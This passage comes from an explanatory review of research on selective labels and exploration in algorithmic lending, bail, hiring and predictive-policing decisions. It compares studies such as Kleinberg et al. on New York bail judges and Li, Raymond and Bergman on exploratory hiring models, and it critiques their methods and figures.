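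All the rules started from a model trained on 500 people drawn at random, with every outcome known, so the fixed cutoff had no historical bias to preserve. It still fell behind, which is evidence that exploration can help even without historical bias. The experiment did not test whether the rules could recover from such bias.

### Limiting the losses

A lender may be unwilling to take losses for that long. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh limit these losses by exploring only within the band below the cutoff described earlier. They prove that a lender which learns only from people above its cutoff will overestimate the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because it never sees the low scorers of either kind. They tested their rule on artificial applicants, census-type income records and FICO scores. Exploration without a lower limit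 could also correct the estimates, but it cost more because it accepted people far below the cutoff. They also show that a fairness constraint can speed up the correction for one group while slowing it for the other.

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, instead cap the share of accepted applicants who turn out badly. Suppose the cap is 15% and the lender's model picks 1,000 applicants of familiar kinds, 7.5% of whom will default. The lender can then add 88 applicants of kinds it knows little about. Even if all 88 default, 163 of the 1,088 loans will be bad, just under 15%. In the experiments, the allowance for such trials started at about this size and shrank every round. By the paper's formula, it reaches zero at round 32.

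The main test used records of about 251,000 Californians, split into 40 batches. These people had not applied for loans, so an income above $50,000 stood in for repayment and an income below it for default. The lender gained 200 on a good loan and lost 500 on a bad one, so it needed a 71% chance of repayment to break even. A second test drew batches of 500 from the German Credit dataset, an old file on 1,000 borrowers.

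Keswani and colleagues tried several versions of their method. The cleanest test of exploration compares two rules that both keep the groups' acceptance rates close, only one of which explores. Revenue below is in thousands per round, and the gap is the percentage-point difference between the groups in the share of good applicants accepted.

| Data and groups | Revenue without exploring | Revenue with exploring | Gap without exploring | Gap with exploring |
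|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian incomes, Black and white | 71.1 | 73.0 | 11 | 8 |
| Californian incomes, men and women | 72.4 | 78.1 | 3 | 7 |
| German Credit, men and women | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6 | 6 |

Exploration raised average revenue in the Californian data and slightly lowered it in the German data. The racial gap narrowed, but the gap between men and women more than doubled, even though the share of good applicants accepted rose over time for both sexes. A reference rule, trained on one batch with every outcome known, earned 75.7, 80.4 and 9.7 in the three comparisons. The exploring rule earned about 3% or 4% less than the reference rule in California and 14% less in Germany. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the racial comparison, the reported error on the exploring rule's revenue was about 12, several times the difference between its revenue and that of the rule that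 did not explore.

Another version also chose its trial applicants so that each group's share of the trials roughly matched its share of the unfamiliar applicants. In the racial comparison, this version earned 74.1 and cut the gap to 6 points. In the German data, it earned 8.8, slightly more than the rule without exploration.

These experiments tested a milder problem than historical bias. Keswani and colleagues built the starting dataset by selecting mostly people who would succeed, without shutting out either group. The lender began with too few failures on record, an error that a lender discovers by making bad loans. Their proofs also do not cover the experiments. The guarantees require more applicants per round than there are possible combinations of features, and a Californian batch had roughly 6,000 people, far fewer than the possible combinations of age, occupation, birthplace and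 other details.

### Rival methods with the wrong cutoff

Keswani and colleagues also ran the earlier exploring rules on the same data. In the racial comparison, Kilbertus and colleagues' rule earned 44.9 per round and Yang and colleagues' rule lost 14.7. This result is the opposite of Yang and colleagues' finding that a lower limit reduces the losses from exploration.

The comparison was uneven, however. Keswani and colleagues ran Kilbertus and colleagues' rule with a break-even point of 60%, copied from the COMPAS experiment, but scored it with payoffs that put the break-even point at 71%. A rule with that setting is designed to accept people with a 65% chance of success, and accepting each of them lowers the score by 45 on average. Yang and colleagues' rule minimizes the number of wrong decisions, which means a cutoff of 50%, and Keswani and colleagues seem to have left that aim unchanged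 when they adapted the code. The wrong cutoff probably explains much of the loss, since 35% of the people this rule accepted had bad outcomes. The test also lasted only 40 rounds, while exploration took about 100 rounds to become worthwhile in the COMPAS experiment.

In the German data, the rule that had done poorly in California earned 9.7, as much as the reference rule and more than any version of Keswani and colleagues' method. Of its loans, 24% were bad, which is well above their cap but below the 29% at which this lender would start to lose money. A strict cap on bad loans can therefore rule out profitable lending, though such a cap may still suit a lender with little capital to absorb a bad year.

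### Trials for the most promising rejects

Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing applicants for trials. They simulated 20,000 loan applicants over ten quarters and built various biases into the data. The lender knew every outcome for the first quarter. In each later quarter, it could set aside between 2% and 10% of its decisions for trials, drawn from applicants with uncertain prospects. One version chose among them at random, another favored those with higher predicted chances of repayment, and a third tried only those whose 95% confidence interval included the cutoff.

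The version that favored applicants with higher predicted chances of repayment earned the most in nearly every setting. It earned more than a lender that retrained without exploring, so by the end exploration had cost it nothing. The second and third versions also tended to have smaller gaps in acceptance rates. The differences in profit were modest, and the winning version did well partly because it chose the safest trials. Like the band below the cutoff, it would give few trials to a group that the model badly underrates.

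In the body of the paper, Lee and colleagues instead favor a method that doesn't explore. It adds to each quarter's profit an estimate of what the lender gained or lost by refusing applicants, and they conclude that it improved fairness at little or no cost. But in their more extensive comparison in an appendix, this method is consistently the least profitable, and it is the worst for fairness when income records are distorted for one group. The printed training formula is also puzzling, because it credits the lender when a refused applicant would have repaid, while Lee and colleagues define a refusal as a gain when the applicant would have defaulted.

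It is also hard to tell which group gained. Lee and colleagues describe one group as the disadvantaged minority, but the equations that generate the data lower the other group's scores. Readers can therefore interpret the size of a gap but not its direction.

Exploration cannot correct some of the simulated biases. If the records wrongly show more defaults for one group, trial loans to that group will produce more wrong records. Every method left a large gap under one bias, which tied a misleading feature to group membership.

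### When loans change the applicants

In the studies described so far, the lender's decisions don't change the applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates lending in which repayment raises a borrower's score by one point on a ten-point scale and default lowers it by one. The lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even and wants to accept the same share of good applicants from each group.

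Selective labels make it easy to mismeasure the share of good applicants a lender accepts. A lender that checks only its own borrowers will find that it accepted 100% of the good ones in both groups, because it accepted everyone on file. Three existing methods that measured the gap between groups this way ended up with true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, about the same as the gap for a lender that pursued only profit.

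Valdrighi and colleagues' method predicts the missing outcomes and uses the predictions to estimate the true gap. It also penalizes the lender when the people it rejects differ too much from those it has accepted, which pushes the lender to accept more people it is unsure about. A variant rejects anyone whose chance of acceptance would be below 25%. Each lender started with a balance of 1,000, and the table shows what it earned beyond that.

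| Lender | Profit | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues only profit | 625 | 38 |
| New method | 246 | 3 |
| New method, no trials below 25% | 326 | 5 |
| Older fairness method that sees every outcome | 157 | 5 |

The new method gave up about 61% of the profit, and the variant gave up 48%. Most of this loss probably came from closing the gap rather than from learning, because the method that saw every outcome, and so had no need to explore, still gave up 75%. The figures also leave out the main cost of learning. They count only the profits from the 10,000 rounds after each lender had practiced for 500,000 decisions, and a real lender would have to pay for that practice.

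In a simulation of a preparatory course for Brazil's national school exam, the new method earned 132 above the starting balance, compared with 220 for pure profit-seeking. It cut the gap in pass rates between groups from 15 points to 12, but no method reached the target of 5. Pass rates in the disadvantaged group rose under every method, with the largest rise under the new one.

A third simulation used the COMPAS data with a break-even point of 90%. One of the older methods finished every run with a balance of exactly 1,000, the same as a court that released nobody, and every other method ended with less. The new method lost only about 9 and had an accuracy gap of 5 points, while the variant lost 44 and had a gap of 2. When almost every release carries an expected immediate loss, a rule can therefore get the best score by releasing nobody, even though it learns nothing that way.

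### Differences from real lending

Several of these files contain only people whom someone had already accepted. Everyone in the German file had received credit. Police can rearrest only people who are free, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the COMPAS records probably have selective labels too. A replay can hide these people's outcomes and reveal them again, but it can't include the people whom the original bank rejected or the court detained. It may therefore understate the losses from exploration. At the Spanish lender described earlier, applicants approved at random fell badly into arrears far more often than those accepted in the usual way. A replay with only the usual borrowers would greatly understate the risk of a trial loan. It could also miss good applicants whom the original lender had rejected out of prejudice, and would then understate how much a lender could learn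 by exploring.

Simulated applicants avoid this gap, but the researcher then decides how much there is to discover. Kilbertus and colleagues put good applicants on the far side of a dip, where only exploration could find them. In the previous section's lending simulation, most rejected applicants were probably bad risks, and a lender with a fixed cutoff did almost as well as one that saw every outcome. Because both results depend on the populations the researchers chose, they show that exploration can be useful under some conditions and nearly unnecessary under others, but not how often real lenders face either.

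The usual baseline is also weaker than what a real lender can do. It refits a logistic regression to the lender's own records and applies the cutoff. Many lenders can also buy records of loans made elsewhere or let staff overrule the score, and both provide some information about people below the cutoff. An exploring rule that beats plain retraining might not beat these alternatives.

Most of the experiments also draw every batch from the same population, so whatever the lender learns stays true. In a real economy, a recession or a new kind of job can make old repayment records misleading. The results of each trial would then be useful for less time, but the lender would also have a reason to keep running new trials.

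The simulated lenders also learn every outcome before their next round of decisions. Keswani and colleagues name this as a simplification, since borrowers repay at different times. If loans in Lee and colleagues' simulation lasted two years, the lender would not learn the results of its first trials, made in the second quarter, until the tenth and last quarter. A court that waited two years for the rearrest records from each COMPAS round would need two centuries to reach round 100. Starting a new round every month would shorten this to just over eight years, but the court would have no complete outcomes to learn from for the first two.

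Delay also increases the amount a lender must risk. The bank in the earlier example, which lent to 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, expected to lose 10 units a month. Some defaults would show up early, but with two-year loans the bank would commit to an expected loss of 240 units before the first group of trial borrowers finished repaying.

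## Evidence from differences between human decision makers

Some institutions already have records with the kind of information that trial loans provide. Judges, loan officers and recruiters disagree about whom to accept. When cases are assigned at random, the lenient ones accept some people whom the strict ones would have rejected, and the institution sees how those people turn out.

Suppose a court sends each new defendant to whichever of two judges is free, until each has seen 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to return. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of defendants should be similar, even in ways nobody recorded. So the lenient judge's 20 extra releases account for the 8 extra failures, and the other 12 people came back. The strict judge detains people like these 20 and never learns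 that 60% of them would have returned, but the court can work this out by comparing the two judges' records.

Economists call this a natural experiment. The choice of judge serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. That condition would fail if the lenient judge also gave sterner warnings about missing a court date. The calculation also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If the lenient judge would release 30 people whom the strict judge would detain, but detain 10 whom the strict judge would release, the lenient judge would still release 20 more people overall, but the 8 extra failures would no longer belong to a single group of people.

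Neither judge's record contains outcomes for the kind of person whom both would detain.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* compares an algorithm with human judges using a method called contraction, which starts with the most lenient judge's releases and removes some of them. In the example, the algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 releases by predicted risk, and the researcher removes the 20 riskiest, treating them as detained. That leaves 70 releases, as many as the strict judge made. If 12 of the 20 had failed to return, 6 failures remain among the 70, compared with the strict judge's 10. In that case, the algorithm chose the additional people to detain better than the strict judge did.

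The algorithm only removes people whom the lenient judge released, so the researcher never has to guess how anyone would have behaved. The method therefore works even when judges act on things they see in court but don't record. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

Contraction can't test the release of anyone the lenient judge detained. If the algorithm rated one of those ten people as safe, no record could confirm or refute the rating. The method therefore tests the lenient judge's ten detentions together with twenty more chosen by the algorithm. It can show that strict judges detain the wrong people, but it can't identify people who could safely be released if every judge detains them.

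### Bail judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to 758,027 pretrial release decisions that followed arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on 443,751 cases and tested it on another 110,938. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Missing court was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

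In New York, a case goes to whichever judge is working in that courtroom at the time. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and divided them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower in the next group and 22.3 points lower in the strictest.

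Even detaining people at random prevents some missed court dates, because people in jail can't miss them. If the second group had picked its extra detainees at random from the people the most lenient group released, it would have prevented 6.6/82.9, or 8%, of the missed dates. The table compares this 8% with what the judges achieved and what the model would have achieved with the same number of detentions.

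| | Second most lenient group | Average of the four stricter groups |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detentions, in percentage points | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Missed dates prevented by choosing at random | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| Missed dates prevented by the judges | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Missed dates prevented by the model | 20.1% | 32.9% |

The stricter judges did only a little better than chance at choosing which additional defendants to detain. The people the second group detained but the most lenient group would have released were about 1.24 times as likely to miss court as the average released defendant. If that average was 15%, as in the data overall, about four in five of them would have returned to court. This estimate depends on comparing judges, so it could not have been made in a court with only one.

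By the model's risk predictions, the judges often chose the wrong defendants to detain. The second group could have drawn all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those they released missed a court date. Stricter groups of judges never released more people than more lenient groups at any level of predicted risk, so the judges mostly agreed with one another on recorded features. This supports the assumption that lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges would.

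Kleinberg and colleagues looked for evidence that the most lenient judges were better at spotting bad risks in person, and report finding none. Such an advantage would have made the combination of lenient judge and model look good because of the judge. They also trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, then released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This second model outperformed the judges by a wide margin. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern in a particular case, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average.

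The study's best-known figures are less secure. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if the model made every decision, New York could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. But the simulation releases some people whom judges had detained, including some whom perhaps no judge would have released. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records, which assumes that judges had no useful unrecorded information. They report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such information. In a separate dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties, the corresponding figures were 19% and 25%.

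Judges may also care about things other than missed court dates, in which case ranking them by that risk alone would misrepresent their skill. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Rambachan analyzed the same 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximizing expected utility, meaning that no stable set of priorities combined with accurate predictions could explain them. The test sets a high bar for identifying mistakes, so 32% is a minimum, and the remaining judges may also have made mistakes. But for most judges, the records do not prove a mistake once we allow for their own priorities and some private information.

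### Counting wrong detentions by race

Judges in New York release white defendants more often than Black defendants. This gap could reflect discrimination or a difference in risk between the groups. Determining which requires knowing the average risk in each group, including defendants who were detained.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated this missing quantity from the differences between judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of white defendants see 15% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 17.5%. If the trend is linear, a judge who released every white defendant would see 20%. Suppose the same method gives 30% for Black defendants.

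Researchers can then count a judge's wrong rejections. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 white defendants, of whom 12 misbehave, and 70 of 100 Black defendants, of whom 14 misbehave.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released (estimated) | 80 | 70 |
| Released and behaved | 68 | 56 |
| Wrongly detained | 12 | 14 |
| Share of well-behaved people wrongly detained | 15% | 20% |

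In this invented example, Black defendants are riskier on average, and the judge also treats equally safe people differently by race. The actual study attributes about two thirds of New York's gap in release rates to unequal treatment of people with the same risk, and the rest to differences in risk. Arnold and colleagues' short summary, also titled *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, adds that 87% of judges release white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants.

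Prejudice explains part of this, and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk, explains another part. In the 2020 version of the paper, Arnold and colleagues trace the statistical discrimination to a higher average risk among Black defendants and to less precise signals of their individual risk. The lower precision fits the earlier model of a firm that judges one of two identical groups less accurately, though the finding doesn't show how the imprecision arose.

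The main weakness is the last step of the extrapolation. Even lenient judges detain some defendants, and the estimate depends on how risky those defendants are. If they are much riskier than the straight line implies, and more so in one group of defendants than in the other, the estimated split between discrimination and risk changes. Recorded misconduct may also be biased, for instance if police rearrest one group more readily for the same behavior. Comparing judges can't correct such a bias, because it would affect every judge's records.

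### Loan examiners in Britain

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2018) studies a British firm that makes high-cost loans. Within each branch, a blind rotation assigns each first-time applicant to a loan examiner of the same nationality, and some examiners approve more loans than others. As with the two judges, comparing examiners shows what happens to marginal applicants, who get a loan only if they are assigned a lenient examiner.

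The study uses a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If examiners hold every group to the same standard, loans to marginal applicants should be equally profitable in each group. If one group is held to a higher standard, loans to its marginal applicants will be more profitable, because examiners have turned away people in that group who would have met the standard for others.

Marginal immigrant applicants earned the firm £566 more than marginal native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Older marginal applicants earned it £348 more than younger ones, more than twice as much. Marginal men and women earned it about the same. Comparing average profits without using the differences between examiners would have suggested much less bias.

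Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since examiners shared their applicants' nationality and tended to be older themselves. Dobbie and colleagues found a better explanation in how the firm evaluated examiners. Long-run profit depends mostly on how many loans a customer goes on to take out, but measuring it takes one to two years, so the firm evaluated examiners on whether the first loan defaulted. By that measure, the examiners showed no bias. Immigrants and older customers were more profitable than others with the same risk of default, but examiners had no incentive to take this into account.

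Exploration alone would not remove this bias. If the firm made trial loans to more immigrants but recorded only first-loan defaults, the results would make its standard look even-handed. The firm would also have to record long-run profit, its actual goal. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that, on marginal decisions, the firm would earn about 58% more per applicant with a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit than it did with the examiners' decisions.

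Equal profits at the margin don't rule out discrimination, as Arnold and colleagues pointed out in 2020. (Dobbie is an author of both studies.) Suppose examiners correctly believe that immigrants are less profitable on average, and so demand stronger evidence from each of them. The marginal applicants of both groups could then be equally profitable, and the test would find no discrimination, even though a good immigrant applicant would be refused more often than an equally good native-born one. A lender of this kind also profits more when customers keep coming back for expensive credit, so a refusal may not always have harmed the applicant.

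### When officials see more than the file contains

The studies discussed so far use differences between officials to judge past decisions. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) use these differences to train a new model. They also work out how much one can learn from such data when officials rely on information outside the file.

Go back to the two judges, and suppose that all their defendants look alike on paper. The natural way to estimate the overall failure rate is to divide the extra failures by the extra releases:

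(18 − 10) / (90 − 70) = 40%.

In general, for people with features *x*, the formula is

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = Cov(*DY*, *Z* | *x*) / Cov(*D*, *Z* | *x*),

where *Z* is the official, *D* is 1 for an acceptance, and *Y* is 1 for the outcome of interest, here a failure to return. Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together.

But 40% can't be the failure rate for all 100 defendants. The lenient judge's releases included 18 failures, so even if all ten detainees would have failed, the rate would be only 28%. The 40% applies to the defendants on whom the judges disagreed, who were riskier than the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if, among people with the same file, those whose release depends most on the choice of judge have the same average risk as the others. That would be true if the lenient judge just released an extra fifth of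 these defendants at random, but not if judges can tell who is riskier from something outside the file.

Without that condition, we can only estimate a range for the failure rate. The range is 18% to 28% from the lenient judge's cases, where we don't know the outcomes for ten people, and 10% to 40% from the strict judge's cases. Both ranges must contain the true rate, so it lies between 18% and 28%. Chen and colleagues show that no method can narrow this range without further assumptions. Adding another official's cases narrows it only if they give a higher minimum or a lower maximum.

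A model can still learn from ranges by preparing for the worst case. Suppose the repayment rate for some kind of borrower lies between 40% and 90%, and the model must predict whether such people repay. If it predicts repayment and the true rate is 40%, it is wrong 60% of the time, when the opposite prediction would have been wrong 40% of the time, so the choice costs 20 points of accuracy. If it predicts default and the true rate is 90%, the choice costs 80 points. The model therefore predicts repayment. (As in apple tasting, both kinds of error count equally here.)

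Chen and colleagues tested the approach on 10,459 approved home loans. They simulated ten loan officers of varying leniency, randomly assigned each application to one, and hid the outcomes of those the officers refused. The simulated officers also used a clue about repayment that the models could not see. The more this clue mattered, the more the new methods gained over a model trained only on accepted applicants. Inverse propensity weighting hardly helped, because it corrects only for recorded features. The worst-case method beat the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula divides by a quantity hard to estimate accurately. Like the German credit file, though, these data include only people the original lender accepted.

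These methods require officials to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider cases in which experts consistently agree, so there are no outcomes from a more lenient colleague. According to Chen and colleagues, the method De-Arteaga's group proposes is to treat the agreement as evidence and record people whom the experts consistently reject as failures. This is sensible when doctors all decline to test a patient who plainly lacks the disease. But if loan officers all share a prejudice against some group, the method would add that prejudice to the data by recording the group's rejected applicants as having defaulted.

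### Recruiters, a predictive model and an exploring model

None of these studies tests a rule that explores. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested one in *Hiring as Exploration*, using the records of a Fortune 500 company that was recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of them on the application alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

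Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing whom to interview:

- **Human recruiters.** These are the company's actual choices.
- **A predictive model.** It estimates each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picks the highest. It learned from the 2016 and 2017 interviews, then retrained after every 100 applicants.
- **An exploring model.** It starts from the same predictions but adds an upper-confidence-bound bonus, which is larger for applicants whose features are rare in its training data.

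The models chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. The comparison covers the 39,947 applications from 2018 onward.

| Chosen by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Predictive model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The predictive model gave them less than half the share of interviews that the recruiters did, even though it kept retraining. The exploring model gave them more than twice the recruiters' share, and the applicants it chose still seemed far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

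The first two columns of figures are counts. The last is an estimate, because most of the people the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing data in three ways.

One comparison used only applicants who had been interviewed, whose outcomes are all known. Li and colleagues trained another model to imitate the recruiters, so that each of these applicants had a score from all three methods, and then compared the top halves of the three rankings. The company had hired 6% of the people favored by the recruiters but not by the exploring model, and 17% of those for whom the reverse was true. The recruiters' scores had no useful relation to who got hired. But this comparison could understate the recruiters' skill, because it doesn't measure how well they reject hopeless applications.

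**Weighting people who resemble the models' choices.** Li and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate outcomes for everyone the models chose, which gave the 32% and 27% in the table. This method assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the recorded features. That is more plausible here than in a courtroom because recruiters saw only the online application. However, they did see some details missing from the models' data, such as the names of colleges, which the data recorded only by rank. The method also assumes that everyone the models chose had some chance of an interview, and Li and colleagues' estimates of those chances were not close to zero.

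The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency selected 50% more applicants for interviews than one at the 25th. The applicants picked by strict recruiters did no better in interviews, as they should have if recruiters had a hidden talent for spotting good applicants. This supports the weighting method. Li and colleagues also studied marginal applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. For the predictive model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%.

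As Li and colleagues say, the three approaches point in the same direction, but they are not equally strong. The comparison of marginal applicants relies least on the recorded features, but it finds gaps of only 2.2 points for the exploring model and 2.9 points for the predictive model. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of between 5 and 6 points for the first gap and about 5 points for the second, so either could be due to chance. The claim that the models would nearly triple the hiring rate therefore depends mainly on the weighting.

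### What the exploring model learned

The study's evidence that an exploring rule would have chosen different people is stronger than its evidence that the rule would have learned from them. Over the whole period, the predictive model's estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points higher than the exploring model's. The two rates were level by the end, but the estimates are too noisy to show a real trend. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned much in those 16 months. Black and Hispanic people also remained a steady share of those the exploring model chose, which at least suggests that their interview results did not lead the model to lower its estimates for them.

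To see the models learn, Li and colleagues had to change the data. They simulated about a year in which Black applicants steadily improved, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model quickly shifted to selecting almost only Black applicants. The predictive model made the same shift much later, because it had selected so few of them for interviews at the start. When they instead made a minority group's applicants worse, the exploring model selected far fewer of them.

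The bonus rewards rare features of any kind, not minority status as such, and Asian applicants were common in this company's data, at 58% of the total. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The estimated hiring rate dropped only slightly. They also tried the predictive model with a quota that matched each group's share of applicants. Its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%, probably because the quota forced it to choose about one Black or Hispanic person from every 100 applications, however strong those applicants were that week.

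### Limits of the hiring study

No company used the exploring model. Li and colleagues ran it on old records, so when it selected an applicant, it could learn the result only if recruiters had interviewed that person. In their example, the model selects 50 theater majors, but the company had interviewed only five, so the model gets five results instead of the 50 it would get in real use. Its estimates stay uncertain for longer, and it keeps selecting theater majors to reduce that uncertainty. Some of the 24.3% may therefore be exploration that a working system would have finished sooner. If the recruiters had picked the five best theater majors, the model would also overestimate the rest. The evidence from strict and lenient recruiters makes this less likely, but can't rule it out for every kind of applicant.

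The measure of quality is a greater concern. An applicant counts as good if the company offered them a job and they accepted, so whether someone was worth interviewing depends on managers' opinions. If managers unfairly mark down Black applicants in interviews, a model that explores will select more of them to interview, few will be hired, and the model will then rate them as weak. Exploration in choosing whom to interview can't correct this prejudice. The measure also counts a strong candidate who took a better offer elsewhere as a failure.

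Li and colleagues checked both problems as far as their data allowed. Models trained to predict whether an applicant would get an offer, regardless of whether they accepted it, gave similar results. Less than 2% of the applicants chosen by the predictive version were Black or Hispanic, compared with about 15% for the exploring version.

Evidence on later performance is much thinner. The company could supply midyear ratings for 180 of the people it hired and promotion records for 233. Those whom recruiters had been most inclined to interview were less likely to get a top rating. High scores from the exploring model were associated with more promotions but had no clear relation to ratings. For the version trained on offers, high scores were associated with better ratings but not with promotions. The predictive models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Because the samples are so small and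 the results so mixed, we can conclude at most that recruiters don't appear to have been passing over easy hires to find better workers. The ratings are also selective labels, since only people who were hired have them.

### What disappears when one rule replaces many officials

These methods all depend on disagreement between decision makers, and a single automated rule removes it. If the company replaced its recruiters with the predictive model and a fixed cutoff, no applicant would get an interview because a lenient recruiter happened to read their application. Researchers could not repeat Li and colleagues' study on the new records, because they would have no marginal applicants to compare and no interviewed applicants resembling the rejected ones to weight.

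When one deterministic rule makes every decision, two of the conditions Chen and colleagues describe fail, because the choice of official no longer affects the decision and some kinds of people have no chance of acceptance. In the example with two judges, the records are consistent with a failure rate between 18% and 28% for a kind of defendant both judges saw. If a deterministic rule detained everyone of that kind, the records would be consistent with any rate from 0 to 100%.

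The loss also affects anyone who wants to audit the rule. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measure whether an algorithm's recommendations discriminate by using differences between bail judges, which is possible because human judges made the recorded decisions. Once a court has followed the algorithm for long enough, auditors can no longer use its records for that check.

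Disagreement between judges harms some defendants. In New York, the most lenient group of judges released 83% of defendants and the strictest 61%, so some people went to jail because of who was on duty that day. Preventing this is one of the best arguments for a common rule. The disagreement was also a poor form of exploration, because nobody chose which defendants to release as a test or how often, and it gave no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

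Automation is often partial. If officials can overrule a model and differ in how often they do, some variation in decisions remains, though it shrinks as they come to trust the model. Old records also remain somewhat useful, as long as applicants and the economy don't change too much. Alternatively, an institution could use a few cutoffs and randomly assign each case to one. With cutoffs of 65% and 75%, a lender would learn about applicants with a predicted chance of repayment between the two. Like the exploration band described earlier, this would miss a good applicant whom the model wrongly rates at 40%.

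## Observations of deployed systems

Police departments, lenders and employers rarely assign cutoffs at random, so researchers usually have to look for the feedback loop in ordinary records. To observe the whole loop in one institution, they would need to know how predictions changed decisions, how those decisions changed the data, and how the new data changed later predictions. The main studies of policing and credit each cover only part of this sequence.

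### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known study of the loop in policing did not observe a working system. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, took the formula that PredPol had published in a journal and ran it on the Oakland police's own records of drug crimes. Johnson, McKenzie and Wong (2024), in *Predictive Policing*, a survey of the mathematics, give the formula for the predicted crime rate in grid square *n* at time *t*:

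λ<sub>*n*</sub>(*t*) = μ<sub>*n*</sub> + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>.

Here μ<sub>*n*</sub> is the square's long-run rate. Each crime already recorded there, at time *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, adds a boost that starts at θω and fades at the rate ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, half the boost is gone after about a week. Like the urn described earlier, the formula does not adjust for how often officers visited the square.

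Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use in Oakland by combining a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, people used drugs at roughly the same rate across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. They then ran the formula for every day of 2011. It mostly picked squares that police records already over-represented, and police following it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

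This run shows a model reproducing a bias in its data, but not a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac ran another simulation in which officers observed 20% more crimes wherever the model sent them. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and untargeted squares then widened. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows only what would happen if targeted patrols recorded more crime. Field data are needed to show whether they do.

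Critics questioned the drug-use estimates, which assume that people use drugs near where they live. In its reply, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) defends the estimates but adds that the feedback loop does not depend on them. Even if the records started out as a fair sample of crime, they would stop being one once police used predictions to decide where to send officers and those officers found additional crime there.

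### The Los Angeles trial

The main empirical reply came from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, described in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Patrol officers got a daily map of 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm drew the map on 249 randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew it on 261 days. The officers did not know which had drawn it.

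The racial make-up of arrests was about the same on algorithm days as on comparison days, both across whole divisions and inside the boxes, and the small differences were well within the range expected by chance. Total arrests in the divisions were no higher on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per crime did not rise in any division.

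The trial could not test for the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated, because drug arrests in the target boxes never entered the model. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues accept this limit and write that "pessimism may be warranted" about systems that learn from arrests or from crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

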